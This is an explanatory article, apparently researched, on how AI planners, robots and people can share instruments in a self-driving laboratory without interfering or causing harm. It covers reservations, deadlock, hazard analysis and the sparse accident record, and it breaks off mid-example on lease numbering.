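# Coordinating robots and AI agents that share an autonomous laboratory, and keeping them safe

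## Who and what acts in a shared autonomous laboratory

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines carry them out, and the results guide the next choice. Chemists, materials scientists and biologists use such laboratories to search through many possible recipes, often overnight with nobody in the room. Early systems typically ran one search on one set of machines. Newer ones let several robots, experiments and AI programs use the same instruments. When machines are shared, two robots can each follow a correct program and still collide, and two experiments that are harmless separately can be dangerous side by side. Coordination here means deciding which robot or program may use what, and when. Safety means that no combination of their actions hurts anyone, wrecks equipment or ruins samples.

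### The closed loop

Many laboratories have robots but are not self-driving. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) calls an automated laboratory self-driving only when its feedback loop includes both choosing experiments and interpreting results. For example, a laboratory where a machine fills the same 96 wells every night becomes self-driving if a program reads the plate in the morning and decides what goes into the wells next. King describes the cycle as prediction, selection of an experiment, physical execution, measurement, learning and renewed selection. The paper traces this design to Eve, a robot for early-stage drug discovery, whose predecessor Adam formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes.

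The A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes new materials from powders, runs this loop through the night. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes how machines mix the powders, spin them with zirconium beads, bake them and scan them with X-rays, with each result feeding the next experiment. When a rack jams or a precursor runs out, work halts and a graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message, then logs in from bed to look through the cameras. The interpreting half of the loop has also had problems. The A-Lab's 2023 *Nature* paper, which reported dozens of new materials, needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

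### An invented laboratory, and one sample's way through it

Real laboratories differ so much that it helps to fix one example. The following laboratory is invented, and all the worked examples use it. It contains:

- a heated reactor block, which holds eight vials at a single temperature;
- a centrifuge, which spins solids out of liquids;
- a liquid chromatograph with mass spectrometer (LC-MS), which separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass;
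- a robot arm, which moves vials between the block and the centrifuge;
- a mobile robot, which carries vials across the room to the LC-MS.

The laboratory runs two campaigns, each a series of experiments with one goal. Campaign A is a search for conditions that raise the yield of a reaction, and campaign B is a search for a solvent in which a different product stays stable when warm. Each campaign has its own AI planner, a program that uses a language model to decide what to do next. "Agent" is a broader term for any robot or program that can act on the laboratory by its own decision, so the mobile robot counts as one if it picks its own route.

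Suppose planner A requests a test of a new catalyst at 80 °C for two hours. The request specifies the chemistry but includes no motor or gripper commands. It goes to the coordinator, the software that tracks all work in the laboratory, grants reservations and enforces laboratory-wide limits (many papers call it the orchestrator). The coordinator finds a free position in the block, confirms that 80 °C would not damage any vial already there, and reserves the block and the arm. It then breaks the request into steps: load the vial, heat, unload, spin, carry, measure.

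Each step passes to a driver, the software that translates a general command into one that a particular instrument accepts. For example, it converts "Set the temperature to 80" into the string of characters specified by the heater's manufacturer. The instrument carries out the command and returns readings. Devices also have interlocks, safeguards that block an action while a condition is unmet, regardless of what the software commands. For example, a latch keeps the centrifuge lid shut while the rotor turns.

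The LC-MS records a trace, and analysis software converts the size of a peak into a yield. The coordinator records the yield under the correct vial and frees the instruments. Planner A then compares the yield with earlier ones and picks the next condition.

Each layer receives less information about a command than the layer above it. Planner A chooses 80 °C for a reason, the coordinator receives the request without most of the reasoning, the driver receives only a number, and the interlock responds only to the one condition it guards. An interlock therefore cannot distinguish a sensible command from a foolish one if both satisfy its condition. In the other direction, a planner cannot learn that a lid is sticking unless someone has written code to report it.

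### AutoDNA

AutoDNA has most of these layers in working form. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built it for experiments on DNA and RNA and published it in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, a preprint by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), had described an earlier version with six language-model agents. Four deal with the chemistry: one designs procedures, one searches the literature, one tracks reagents, and one proposes explanations for disappointing results. The other two deal with the machines. The Program Developer writes control code, and the Hardware Executor and Validator schedules and runs it based on the instruments' current status. This last agent is the coordinator in the sense used above, although a language model drives it too.

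AutoDNA's equivalent of a driver is an "atomic service", the team's term for a piece of code that performs one function of one instrument and includes a description in ordinary language. A thermal cycler, which heats and cools small tubes, has one service to set the temperature and another to start the reaction. The Program Developer extracts these services from the instrument's documentation. To test the effect of the descriptions, Wu and colleagues requested the same nucleic acid test with and without them. The Program Developer produced only abstract pseudocode without the descriptions, but with them it produced code that ran and added a step nobody had specified, closing the tube lids during incubation. It also detected that the code was missing a transfer step, an error that would have made the thermal cycler and the fluorescence reader run on empty wells.

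In the longest demonstration, a digital message was written into DNA, stored, sequenced and decoded. In the preprint, this took 162.9 hours, just under a week, and used 25 instruments and 9,365 hardware steps. The *Nature* version is larger, with 11,382 operations on more than 20 kinds of equipment, and the data was recovered without errors, according to *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026).

Accounts differ on how much people were involved in the run. The preprint says that they only replenished reagents. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, lists more tasks from the *Nature* paper: people built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, restocked supplies, interpreted some of the results and stepped in after a few equipment failures. Turner's list is more useful for judging safety because it includes more of the occasions when somebody reaches into a working machine.

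### The Model Hardware Standard

Most laboratories still write drivers one instrument at a time, and a driver written for one group's software often doesn't work with another's. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, opened a research preview of a common specification called the Model Hardware Standard. It began as a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus and works with any device that has a programmable interface. Agents built on other companies' models can also use it.

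A driver written to the standard reduces an instrument to simple "read" and "write" commands, such as getting or setting the temperature, and makes the device discoverable on the network in a standard format. Laboratory staff can use ordinary language to add facts that the code alone would not reveal, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver uses this information to generate a reference file listing what the device can measure, what an agent may adjust, and which safety limits the driver will enforce. An agent can then send commands directly or combine them in a script, which runs without the model reasoning at each step. A planner that has launched such a script may no longer be following it when circumstances change.

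The specification's text does not appear to be public yet. At launch, Digital Trends's *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* reported that there was no firm release date, no public schema and no governance model. Anthropic intends to open-source the standard after the preview, but according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Tests New Way For Claude To Work With Robots* it declined to give a timeline. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic's announcement still described the release as upcoming. Early trials exist, but outsiders cannot yet read how the limits work. It matters whether a limit is enforced in the driver or in the device, because a limit in the driver applies only to commands that pass through the driver. Someone using the manufacturer's own program at the instrument's keyboard may bypass it, so a laboratory also needs interlocks.

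The standard also specifies drivers but not a coordinator. Anthropic's announcement explains how one agent can operate many devices, but not how two agents with different goals would share one device.

### Three ways of sharing

Laboratories can share instruments under one program, one coordinator, or no common controller. In practice, these arrangements differ in how much information the software making a decision can get about what other users of the instruments will do next.

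The simplest arrangement is several robots under one program. The best-known hardware example is the University of Liverpool's mobile robots. According to the review *Progress of Artificial Intelligence in Drug Synthesis and Prospect of Its Application*, the first, from 2020, was a single robot that weighed about 430 kg and completed 688 experiments. Another review, *Emerging trends in the optimization of organic synthesis through high-throughput tools*, describes how it moved between eight separate stations during an eight-day search over ten variables. In *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry*, Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues (2024) later used several mobile robots to operate a synthesis laboratory's equipment within one modular workflow.

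If a single program ran the whole hypothetical laboratory, one plan would include the next moves of both the arm and the mobile robot. The program could not plan beyond the current experiment with certainty, because the choice of the next one would depend on a result that did not exist yet. But since nothing else would be making choices, the whole plan would be up to date once the program picked the next experiment.

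Wu and colleagues built AutoDNA to run several users' campaigns under one coordinator. The Program Developer writes each user's code as if that user had the instruments alone, and the Hardware Executor then combines the procedures. In a test with three simultaneous requests, the code for one required a heater that the coordinator had already assigned to another. The coordinator reported the conflict, and the Program Developer rewrote the procedure for a thermal cycler, which can hold a steady temperature just as well. The three jobs together finished 168.8 minutes sooner than they would have in a simple queue.

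That result is real but narrow. The test involved three requests, one conflict, and a spare instrument that could do the same work, and it compared the system with running everything in sequence, which almost any overlap would beat. The preprint's headline claim of a threefold gain for several users seems to be based on a different test, in which the system merged one user's parallel procedures and cut the time from 1,434.7 to 398.7 minutes.

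The hypothetical laboratory has only one reactor block, so its coordinator cannot move a campaign to another one. It can reserve the block for campaign B from 16:00, but at 15:50 planner A may receive a new LC-MS trace and request two more hours at 80 °C. The coordinator had every existing request when it made the reservation, but planner A had not yet sent this one. Late requests like this result from the closed loop, because each planner deliberately waits for the latest result before deciding. Planner B has even less information than the coordinator, since it receives only a start time or a refusal, perhaps without a reason.

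Without the coordinator, both planners would send commands straight to the drivers. Planner B could still read the block's temperature and check whether the heater is on, but it could not see what planner A intends to do. If the block is at 80 °C, planner B cannot tell whether the run will end in five minutes or five hours. A more awkward case arises when the block has cooled to 25 °C with the heater off because planner A is waiting for a measurement before it reheats the same vials. The block looks free to planner B, which sets it to 40 °C for its own samples. The driver accepts the value because it is well within limits, and no interlock trips. Campaign A's vials then warm up at the wrong time, even though both planners acted reasonably on what they could observe.

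Published accounts of two independent AI planners sharing one set of instruments are hard to find. In the closest cases, a single planner directs experiments remotely in another organization's laboratory. The review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* describes a 2021 project in which a company's control system ran a government laboratory's screening robots through a messaging protocol built for the purpose. The project needed to test only 7% of the possible combinations. More recently, Che, Thavarajah and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected an OpenAI model to Ginkgo Bioworks' automated cloud laboratory, which receives experiments over a network. The model cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. This took two months and more than 36,000 different reaction mixtures, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments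 run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

People are the everyday example of this problem, because a chemist at the bench has plans that no controller holds. In *Human-Aware Robot Behaviour in Self-Driving Labs*, Veeramani (2026) describes how mobile robots at Liverpool behave when a person needs the same equipment. The robots detect obstructions with LiDAR, a laser rangefinder, and stop and wait if someone is in the way. LiDAR can detect the person, but not whether she is about to use the instrument or is already using it and will soon leave. Veeramani proposes a model that predicts her intention from what she is doing and distinguishes preparation from brief use, so that the robot can respond before the way is clear. The model is meant to infer information that a shared schedule would have contained. Veeramani describes the work as an initial study.

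Two AI planners without a coordinator would have to guess each other's plans in the same way, and connecting such planners to laboratory machines is getting easier. Tecan, which makes liquid-handling robots, is adding support for the Model Hardware Standard so that AI agents can discover and operate its machines directly. cash.ch's *Tecan und Nvidia treiben die Automatisierung von Laboren mithilfe von KI voran* reports that Tecan is also preparing with Nvidia for agents that plan, simulate and run experiments on these machines, with monitored access rights and a log of every action. A laboratory could use such a log to work out afterwards which planner reheated the block, but planner B needed to know beforehand that planner A was coming back.

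## Listing how the agents can interfere with one another

Planner B can spoil planner A's work in other ways besides reheating the block under campaign A's vials. A laboratory needs to list these before it chooses a reservation or scheduling protocol, because each protocol deals with only some of them. A team that starts from locks (exclusive rights to use something until the holder releases it) will probably list the instruments, which are the obvious things to lock, but may overlook the waste bottle that both campaigns drain into.

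The invented laboratory has five parties that can interfere with one another: the two planners, the arm, the mobile robot and the people who come in. For each of the ten pairs, the team can ask whether the two share an instrument, space, a sample, information, time, or supplies and utilities. That makes sixty questions, most with short answers. For each real hazard it finds, the team writes down how the hazard arises, one concrete case, and a sign that would alert an operator. Choosing the sign takes some thought, because a lot of interference triggers no alarm and produces a wrong but plausible result.

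### What the agents share

Two agents that share an instrument can disrupt each other's runs by changing its settings. For example, planner B might switch the LC-MS to a different solvent mixture between two of campaign A's samples. The column that separates the compounds needs several minutes to adjust, and if the next run starts too early, campaign A's peaks appear at the wrong times. An operator could detect this with a reference compound, which should leave the column at the same time in every run. Sharing instruments can also cause a deadlock, in which planner A holds the arm and waits for the centrifuge while planner B holds the centrifuge and waits for the arm. An operator would see two jobs waiting while both machines stand idle.

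The obvious hazard on the floor and the bench is a collision. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an inexperienced researcher who sets a wrong target location and sends a robot arm into an expensive piece of equipment. Robots can also leave things in each other's path. If an arm drops a vial off the bench, a mobile robot may drive through the spill. According to *PREVENT* (2025), which covers mobile robots in chemistry laboratories, robots cannot use laser rangefinders and force sensors to detect obstacles as small as a vial, a contaminated glove or a puddle. The drop itself may also go unnoticed until the operator finds a vial missing from a rack.

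Samples get mixed up when agents disagree about which vial is which. For example, the arm puts one of campaign A's vials into the neighbouring slot. The mobile robot comes for campaign B's vial and takes campaign A's to the LC-MS instead. The measurement is good, but the coordinator files it under campaign B. Planner B finds none of its product and concludes that the solvent destroyed it. The same trace shows the error, because the mass of campaign A's product appears where campaign B's should be.

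Interference through information happens when one agent acts on another's incorrect record. Say a vial slips from the gripper and stays in position 3 of the block, but the arm reports the transfer as complete. The coordinator marks the position as free, and the arm later lowers one of campaign B's vials onto the one still there. An operator might see an unusual force reading as the vial goes down, or a camera image that doesn't match the record. Robots do misjudge their own state in practice. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) examined faults in programs that use the Robot Operating System, a common open-source framework. Seven of the faults gave a robot a false reading of its own state, such as its position or the angle of a joint.

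One agent can distort another's results by delaying its samples, without touching them. Suppose campaign A's product slowly breaks down in solution. Planner B fills the LC-MS queue for the evening, so campaign A's vials wait four hours and the measured yields come out low. Planner A wrongly attributes the low yields to the catalyst. An operator could find the real cause by plotting yield against waiting time.

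Agents can exhaust a shared supply when each checks the stock without allowing for what the other will use. For example, two planners both read that 200 ml of solvent remain in the LC-MS bottle, and each starts a batch that needs 150 ml. The bottle runs dry during the second batch, and the pump draws air, which makes its pressure unsteady. The same can happen with nitrogen, electricity, ventilation and waste capacity. The waste bottle needs its own entry because it can also create a combined hazard, which is a danger produced by actions that are each safe alone. Two liquids that are harmless apart may react inside it.

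At night an operator sees none of these signs unless software detects them. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses stations with colour, depth and infrared cameras to detect fires, injured workers and missing protective equipment. Fires near mobile robots could be especially severe because the robots carry flammable lithium batteries. On data from a laboratory with three mobile robots, *Chemist Eye* scored 88% on spotting possible hazards and 95% on deciding how to respond.

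Cameras are less useful for subtler mistakes. In *LabRobFail*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models, which interpret images as well as text, recordings from a simulated chemistry laboratory and asked whether the robot had failed. General-purpose models answered correctly 47% to 60% of the time, close to chance on a yes-or-no question. The newest OpenAI model in the test was GPT-5.4, so current models may do better. A model the team trained for the task reached 91% in environments it had already seen, and robots' success rates rose by 4 to 16 percentage points when it supervised their work. The simulated failures cover perception, grasping, motion, logic and safety, but all are errors by a single robot. Even the specialized model was therefore not trained to detect cases where two robots each work correctly but spoil each other's results.

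### Four questions to ask of every command

The sixty questions still depend on somebody thinking of the right case. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, makes the search more systematic by going through the commands one at a time. Older methods such as fault tree analysis start with an accident and work back to the failures that could cause it. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) explains that STPA also covers accidents caused by how components interact when none of them fails. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) considers STPA for cars that, much like planners A and B, must work together even though different companies may have designed them.

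*RL-STPA* (2026) divides the method into five steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them.
2. Draw who commands what, and what feedback comes back.
3. Find the commands that could be unsafe.
4. Work out why an agent might give them.
5. Turn the answers into safety rules.

The possible losses at the invented laboratory's centrifuge are an injury, a damaged machine, a ruined sample and a false result. The rotor has four places in two opposite pairs and shakes unless opposite vials weigh nearly the same, so an unbalanced rotor is one hazard. A robot arm in the path of the lid is another. Campaign A uses a solid catalyst, which keeps reacting until the centrifuge separates it from the liquid. Campaign B uses thin-walled vials that tolerate only a lower speed.

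In the control diagram, both planners send requests to the coordinator, which commands the arm and the centrifuge through their drivers. The centrifuge reports its rotor speed and whether the lid is open. It has no sensor to identify the vials inside, so the coordinator relies on its own record of what the arm loaded.

The third step is to check, for each command, whether harm follows if it is missing, if an agent gives it wrongly, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it stops too soon or too late. The table applies these four checks to spinning and to moving the lid.

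| Command and fault | What happens with two planners | Safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Spin: missing | Planner B's jobs keep the centrifuge busy, and campaign A's vials wait. The catalyst goes on reacting, so the yield reads too high. | Before heating starts, book the centrifuge for when it ends. |
| Spin: wrongly given | Planner A orders its usual speed while one of campaign B's thin vials is in the rotor. The vial breaks. | Never exceed the lowest speed rating of any vial in the rotor, whichever campaign owns it. |
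| Spin: wrong time or order | Planner B orders a spin when the arm has loaded only one of campaign A's two vials. The rotor shakes. | Spin only when loading is complete and opposite places match in weight. |
| Spin: stopped too soon | Planner B has an urgent vial and stops campaign A's ten-minute spin after four minutes. Solids stay in the liquid and clog the LC-MS. | Except in an emergency, only the campaign that ordered a spin may shorten it. Record a shortened spin as incomplete. |
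| Spin: stopped too late | Planner A extends its spin to thirty minutes. Campaign B's warm vials cool in the queue. | Treat an extension as a new request. |
| Open lid: missing | Planner B sends the arm in on the assumption that planner A left the lid open. The arm pushes a vial against the closed lid. | Let the arm approach only when the sensor shows an open lid. |
| Open lid: wrongly given | Planner B orders the lid open while campaign A's vials are spinning. Without a latch, the arm could reach into a moving rotor. | Keep the latch as an interlock, and tell planner B why the command failed. |
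| Close lid: wrong time or order | Planner B orders the lid closed while the arm is lifting out campaign A's vial. The lid hits the arm. | Close the lid only when the arm is clear of it. |

Planner A cannot follow most of these rules by itself, because they depend on what planner B has loaded or still needs, so the coordinator has to enforce them. Where the harm is physical, the device should also have its own safeguard, such as the latch or a sensor that stops an unbalanced rotor.

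The fourth step is to find reasons a bad command might still get through. In the case of the broken vial, the coordinator might have allowed the higher speed because its record showed an empty rotor. Perhaps the arm's report never arrived, or a chemist put the vial in by hand. For human operators, *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists missing or late feedback, a mistaken understanding of what the system is doing, and errors in the written instructions. All of these could mislead an AI planner too. The speed rule therefore needs a further check, such as a camera above the rotor to verify the record before each spin.

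The resulting rules should be specific enough to test. To test the speed rule, a technician can load an empty vial, register it with a low speed rating and have planner A order its usual spin, which the coordinator should refuse.

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) calls STPA difficult to carry out and notes that finding the unsafe commands depends heavily on the analyst's expertise. An analyst who didn't know that solids clog an LC-MS would have left that harm out of the table. STPA is also a worst-case method, as *RL-STPA* points out. It can show that a vial might break, but not whether that is more likely than a clogged column. To rank the rows by likelihood, a laboratory would need to know how often each harm has happened elsewhere.

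### The record of accidents and everyday faults

That record is very thin. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (Leong, Griesbach and colleagues, 2024), a perspective published in *Nature Reviews Chemistry* in 2025, compares these laboratories with self-driving cars and calls for safeguards against everything from near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) to catastrophic failures. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) gives six reported deaths in cars with automated driving functions since January 2016, but there seems to be no comparable count for self-driving laboratories.

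Later work has tried to fill in the picture. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which proposes a safety architecture for self-driving laboratories, lists four kinds of incident from "documented" deployments:

- reactions that released more heat than the equipment could remove, under conditions that an AI had recommended;
- robot collisions, after incomplete spatial models or blocked sensors;
- misidentified materials, which led to incompatible combinations of reagents;
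- departures from protocol that compromised containment in biological experiments.

The paper gives no source, site or date for any of them, so they are better treated as plausible types than as confirmed events.

*Safe-SDL* describes two other cases in more detail. In one, an AI planner ordered a catalyst to be added all at once. A simulation predicted a spike to 300 °C, the safety software blocked the command, and the planner switched to dropwise addition over thirty minutes. The paper does not say where or when this happened, which weakens it as an example of a near miss. In the other case, taken from earlier literature, a mass spectrometer could not distinguish a by-product from the intended compound because the two had the same mass, so the system continued to the next steps and produced a complex mixture. Nobody was hurt, but a wrong identification like this could make a later step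 dangerous.

Everyday faults are better documented. Sisson reports spilled samples at the A-Lab, as well as the jammed racks and missing precursors that wake graduate students. Automata (2026) names loading mistakes and changes in run order as likely reasons for a protocol to fail. The company sells laboratory automation and was promoting its error-recovery software, but the explanation is believable. A second campaign can also change the run order.

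Evidence from outside laboratories helps a little. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* gives a real example of a command that stops too late, in which a fault left a robot stuck on its last speed command and it kept moving. *Robot Accident Investigation* found 43 robot accidents in US workplace records going back to 1984, all with injuries and 29 fatal. It also cites an analysis of 25 severe accidents between 1989 and 2006, in which only about 20% happened while the machines were running undisturbed. Many happened while somebody was dealing with a fault. If laboratories resemble factories in this respect, the riskiest moment at the A-Lab is when a student goes in to free the jammed rack.

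Several other hazards in this section, including the arm that hits expensive equipment and the fire beside a lithium battery, are hypothetical examples rather than reported events. The more than 20,000 robot runs in the LabRobFail collection are all simulated. Wang and colleagues explain that collecting real failures is expensive and dangerous.

Self-driving laboratories appear to have no public incident database of their own, but general ones exist. CAS's *Safety in numbers* describes the Chemical Safety Library, to which chemists contribute reaction incidents and near misses, and which had more than 8,000 users from 96 countries. UC Santa Barbara's *Close Call/Near Miss Reporting* publishes the university's near misses, including a broken acetone bottle, and points to a database of laboratory-acquired infections that records the equipment involved. A chemist could use these to learn which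 reagents are dangerous together, but they are less likely to show how often one planner interrupts another's spin.

A short list of accidents is weak evidence of safety. The list could be short partly because the quantities are small. The review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* notes that these laboratories typically handle too little reagent for a large fire or explosion, but a small quantity does not protect against an organism that can multiply. Accidents could also be going unreported. R&D World describes an explosion in a conventional university laboratory in which a student lost three fingers. The research group had already had two near misses, and the university had formally documented neither.

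### Physical limits and poor choices

*Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on gels, polymers and similar materials, argues that self-driving laboratories fail more often because the software's decisions don't work in practice than because it picks a slightly inferior experiment. The software may choose a mixture that separates, a liquid that clogs the dispenser, a gel that sets too early, or a setting outside the instrument's range. Drifting instruments and ageing reagents then make its predictions worse. The survey gives no counts to support the comparison.

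The everyday faults at the A-Lab fit the claim, since jams, spills and shortages are all physical. But physical faults are much easier to notice. A jam stops the run and triggers an e-mail alert, whereas a poorly chosen experiment ends normally with a valid measurement that gives the planner very little new information. A count of stopped runs would therefore favour the physical explanation even if poor choices wasted more time.

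The two causes also overlap. If planner A requests a mixture that clogs the dispenser, one laboratory might record the failure as a blocked needle and another as a bad choice of experiment. Chen and colleagues recommend that the software learn which experiments are feasible, which would improve its choices and reduce blockages. Other failures belong in neither group because they involve the interpretation of results. Examples are the dispute over the A-Lab's new materials and the by-product that the mass spectrometer could not distinguish.

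The claim is therefore a plausible explanation of why runs stop, particularly with materials that clog and set. It is a much less convincing explanation of why a campaign reaches a wrong conclusion, and it leaves out some of the interference described above. For example, campaign A's vials can wait four hours for the LC-MS even when both planners have chosen sensible experiments and every instrument is within its limits.

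Better records could show how many of a shared laboratory's failures would not have happened without a second agent. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* recommends that studies report error rates for each step, how the system failed, and whether it recovered. A shared laboratory could add to each entry which agents were active at the time and what they were sharing.

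## Reserving instruments and samples

A lock would have stopped planner B from reheating the reactor block under campaign A's vials. Planner A would have kept its lock on the block while it waited for the LC-MS result, and the coordinator would have refused planner B's request for 40 °C. But locks waste instrument time, since the block would have stood idle for the whole wait. Work also stalls when two agents each hold a lock the other needs, or when an agent crashes without releasing its lock.

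### What to lock

One lock per instrument is often too coarse. If both campaigns need 80 °C, for example, a single lock would stop them from sharing the block's eight positions. *Optimal Resource Utilization for Autonomous Laboratory Orchestrators* (McDannald, Tisaranni and Joress, 2026) describes a finer scheme for a robotic platform at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that makes porous crystals called metal-organic frameworks. Every component has a lock, and a component that can hold several samples also has a lock for each position. A heater block with four positions therefore has five locks, and the invented laboratory's block would have nine. A position lock keeps the arm from lowering a second vial into an occupied position. The block's own lock can protect what the positions share, such as the temperature. At NIST, the positions also share an opening time,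 because pressure builds up in the sealed slots and the whole block must cool before the arm takes out any vial.

The A-Lab's software reserves positions too. Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2024) report in *AlabOS* that it had handled about 3,500 samples, using 28 devices with 289 sample positions. A task requests the devices and positions it needs, and a central resource manager grants them. The software also records where each sample is and which task has reserved that position.

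Locks on samples prevent duplicate work as well as mix-ups. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), an AI planner ran a real LC-MS at the University of Toronto under a limit on the number of injections. It made 465 calls to its software tools, and automatic checks refused or postponed 12 of them. Three would each have wasted an injection by queuing a sample twice. Two were conflicts over the instrument's "claim", the team's word for a lock, and one came when the queue was full, at 20 runs. After the conflicts the planner resubmitted its samples one at a time, and when the queue was full it waited. This is encouraging, but it comes from one planner on one instrument. Another check blocked three identical repeated calls, because a planner that keeps repeating refused calls could get stuck in a loop.

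A lock restrains only the software that checks it, which is why Liu and colleagues call their claims cooperative. Near the end of the campaign, a researcher asked for two failed samples to go back in the queue. The planner resubmitted one, but the service on the LC-MS computer refused the request because somebody was operating the instrument directly from the manufacturer's program. Both samples ended the campaign without usable data. It is harder to prevent someone from starting a manual run on an instrument that is already claimed, because the manufacturer's program doesn't check for claims.

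AlabOS is stricter with its own tasks. They cannot contact a device directly, and a device manager checks each command to confirm that the task has reserved the device. A person at a furnace's control panel can still bypass this check. However, operators can pause a device on a dashboard before they work on it, and the software then stops assigning it to tasks.

### Getting out of a deadlock

In the deadlock described earlier, planner A holds the arm and planner B holds the centrifuge. Suppose campaign B's vials have finished spinning but are still in the rotor. Planner B can't release the centrifuge until the arm unloads them, and planner A keeps the arm reserved until the arm has loaded campaign A's vials into the centrifuge.

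Computer scientists studying operating systems identified four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock like this:

1. Mutual exclusion: only one agent at a time can use the arm or the centrifuge.
2. Hold and wait: each planner keeps one machine while it waits for the other.
3. No pre-emption: nobody can take a machine away from the planner that holds it.
4. Circular wait: planner A is waiting for planner B, and planner B is waiting for planner A.

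Removing any one of the four conditions prevents deadlock. A second centrifuge would reduce competition, but it costs money and both could be full. The other three conditions depend on rules that the coordinator can change.

Locking instruments in a fixed order prevents the circular wait. If every planner must lock the centrifuge before the arm, planner A leaves the arm free while it waits for planner B to release the centrifuge. Planner B can then take the arm, unload its vials and release both. McDannald and colleagues' software locks a place in the heater or centrifuge before it locks the arm, then releases the arm after each move so that it can work elsewhere while the vial heats or spins. However, somebody has to rank every instrument, including each new one, and a planner may have to lock an instrument that comes early in the order long before it needs it.

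Ranking the machines does not prevent every deadlock, because vials travel in both directions. Suppose the block and the centrifuge are both full, and one of campaign A's vials must go from the block to the centrifuge while one of campaign B's must go the other way. Each vial occupies the place the other needs, so the arm is free but has nowhere to put either one. A rack with a spare place solves this. On the NIST platform, every vial starts in a rack, so it always has a place to return to. The invented laboratory could do the same by reserving one rack position for each vial in use.

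With all-at-once acquisition, the coordinator grants planner A both machines or neither, which removes hold and wait. But if planner A keeps both for the whole job, the arm sits idle during a ten-minute spin, or during two hours of heating if the job uses the block. A request for several machines may also wait a long time before all of them are free at once.

AlabOS allows combined requests, but Fei and colleagues recommend splitting long jobs into smaller ones. In their example, a heating task reserves a furnace with eight positions, then requests the arm, loads the samples and releases the arm. After heating, it requests the arm again to unload. This frees the arm during heating but brings back hold and wait, because the task keeps the furnace while it waits for the arm. This is safe if every programmer reserves the furnace before the arm. The example follows that order, but the paper describes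 no rule to enforce it.

AlabOS can also give unloading a higher priority than loading. Fei and colleagues suggest this for the X-ray diffractometer, because the arm must remove one sample before it can insert the next. Priority helps if both tasks are waiting for the arm. It would not resolve the deadlock above, because planner A already holds the arm and AlabOS does not take a device away from a task that holds it.

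Time limits remove the third condition by letting the coordinator take back something a planner holds. For example, after planner A has waited five minutes, the coordinator could reclaim the arm and give it to planner B. If the arm is gripping one of campaign A's vials, it must put the vial down first, and the spare rack position can be used for this too. A limit that is too short interrupts useful work. If both planners give up and retry at the same moment, they can block each other again, so each should wait a different, preferably random, length of time before retrying.

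HELAO-async, laboratory software from the California Institute of Technology, avoids some deadlocks by controlling linked devices through one program. *Orchestrating nimble experiments across interconnected labs* (Guevarra, Kan and colleagues, 2023) explains that each series of experiments has its own orchestrator, which sends requests to the shared device's server. The server queues the requests and decides their priority. Devices that depend on each other can share a server, which can, for example, open a valve before starting a pump and stop the pump before closing the valve.

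In the invented laboratory, a single server for the arm and the centrifuge could treat "load, spin, unload" as one action, so neither planner could hold one device while waiting for the second. However, the arm also serves the reactor block, so a hot vial might have to wait for a spin to finish. Guevarra and colleagues advise putting as few devices as possible behind a shared server. But if loading and spinning are separate actions, planner B's spin could enter the queue between planner A's load and planner A's spin. Guevarra and colleagues' laboratory shares a robotic sample handler between several kinds of experiment, but their public demonstration is a simulation in which two orchestrators work through recorded data. The resource they share is a program that chooses experiments.

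A planner can also block others by locking a machine too early. McDannald and colleagues make each task check its prerequisites before it takes any lock. If a vial needs twenty more minutes of heating, the task waits without reserving the centrifuge. They warn that hoarding machines could otherwise halt a whole campaign. But their centrifuge procedure waits for every vial in a batch to arrive before it checks the balance and spins. The published version has no time limit, so if the arm drops one of six vials, the other five could wait in the locked centrifuge indefinitely. The paper presents computed schedules but no results from a physical run, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

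Even without a deadlock, one planner may never get its turn while others keep working, a problem called starvation. AlabOS ranks requests from 1 to 100, with 20 as normal, and serves equally ranked requests in order of arrival. If planner B keeps submitting requests at 50, planner A's request at 20 may never reach the front. The usual remedy is to raise a request's priority the longer it waits. A strict first-come queue, like the one Liu and colleagues used, prevents starvation but still lets one planner fill all 20 places. At 15 minutes a run, the time they assumed in their simulations, everyone else would wait five hours. Limiting how many runs each campaign may queue would prevent that.

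### Leases and grant numbers

A planner that crashes cannot release its locks. Laboratories can therefore use leases, which are locks that expire unless the holder renews them. For example, planner A might lease the centrifuge for ten minutes and renew it every two. If A crashes, the renewals stop, and the centrifuge becomes available when the lease expires.

Renewal shows that a planner is running, but not that it is making progress. In the deadlock above, both planners are working normally, so both would keep renewing while they waited for each other. The coordinator must therefore also limit the total time a planner may hold an idle machine.

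Leases also create a new risk, because a command can arrive after the lease it depended on has expired. To detect this, the coordinator gives every grant a number that is higher than the last, and each command carries the number of the grant it was sent under. Here is how this would work with an empty centrifuge:

1. At 14:00 the coordinator grants planner A lease 7 for ten minutes.
2. At 14:01 planner A sends "open lid", but a network fault delays the command and blocks every renewal after it.
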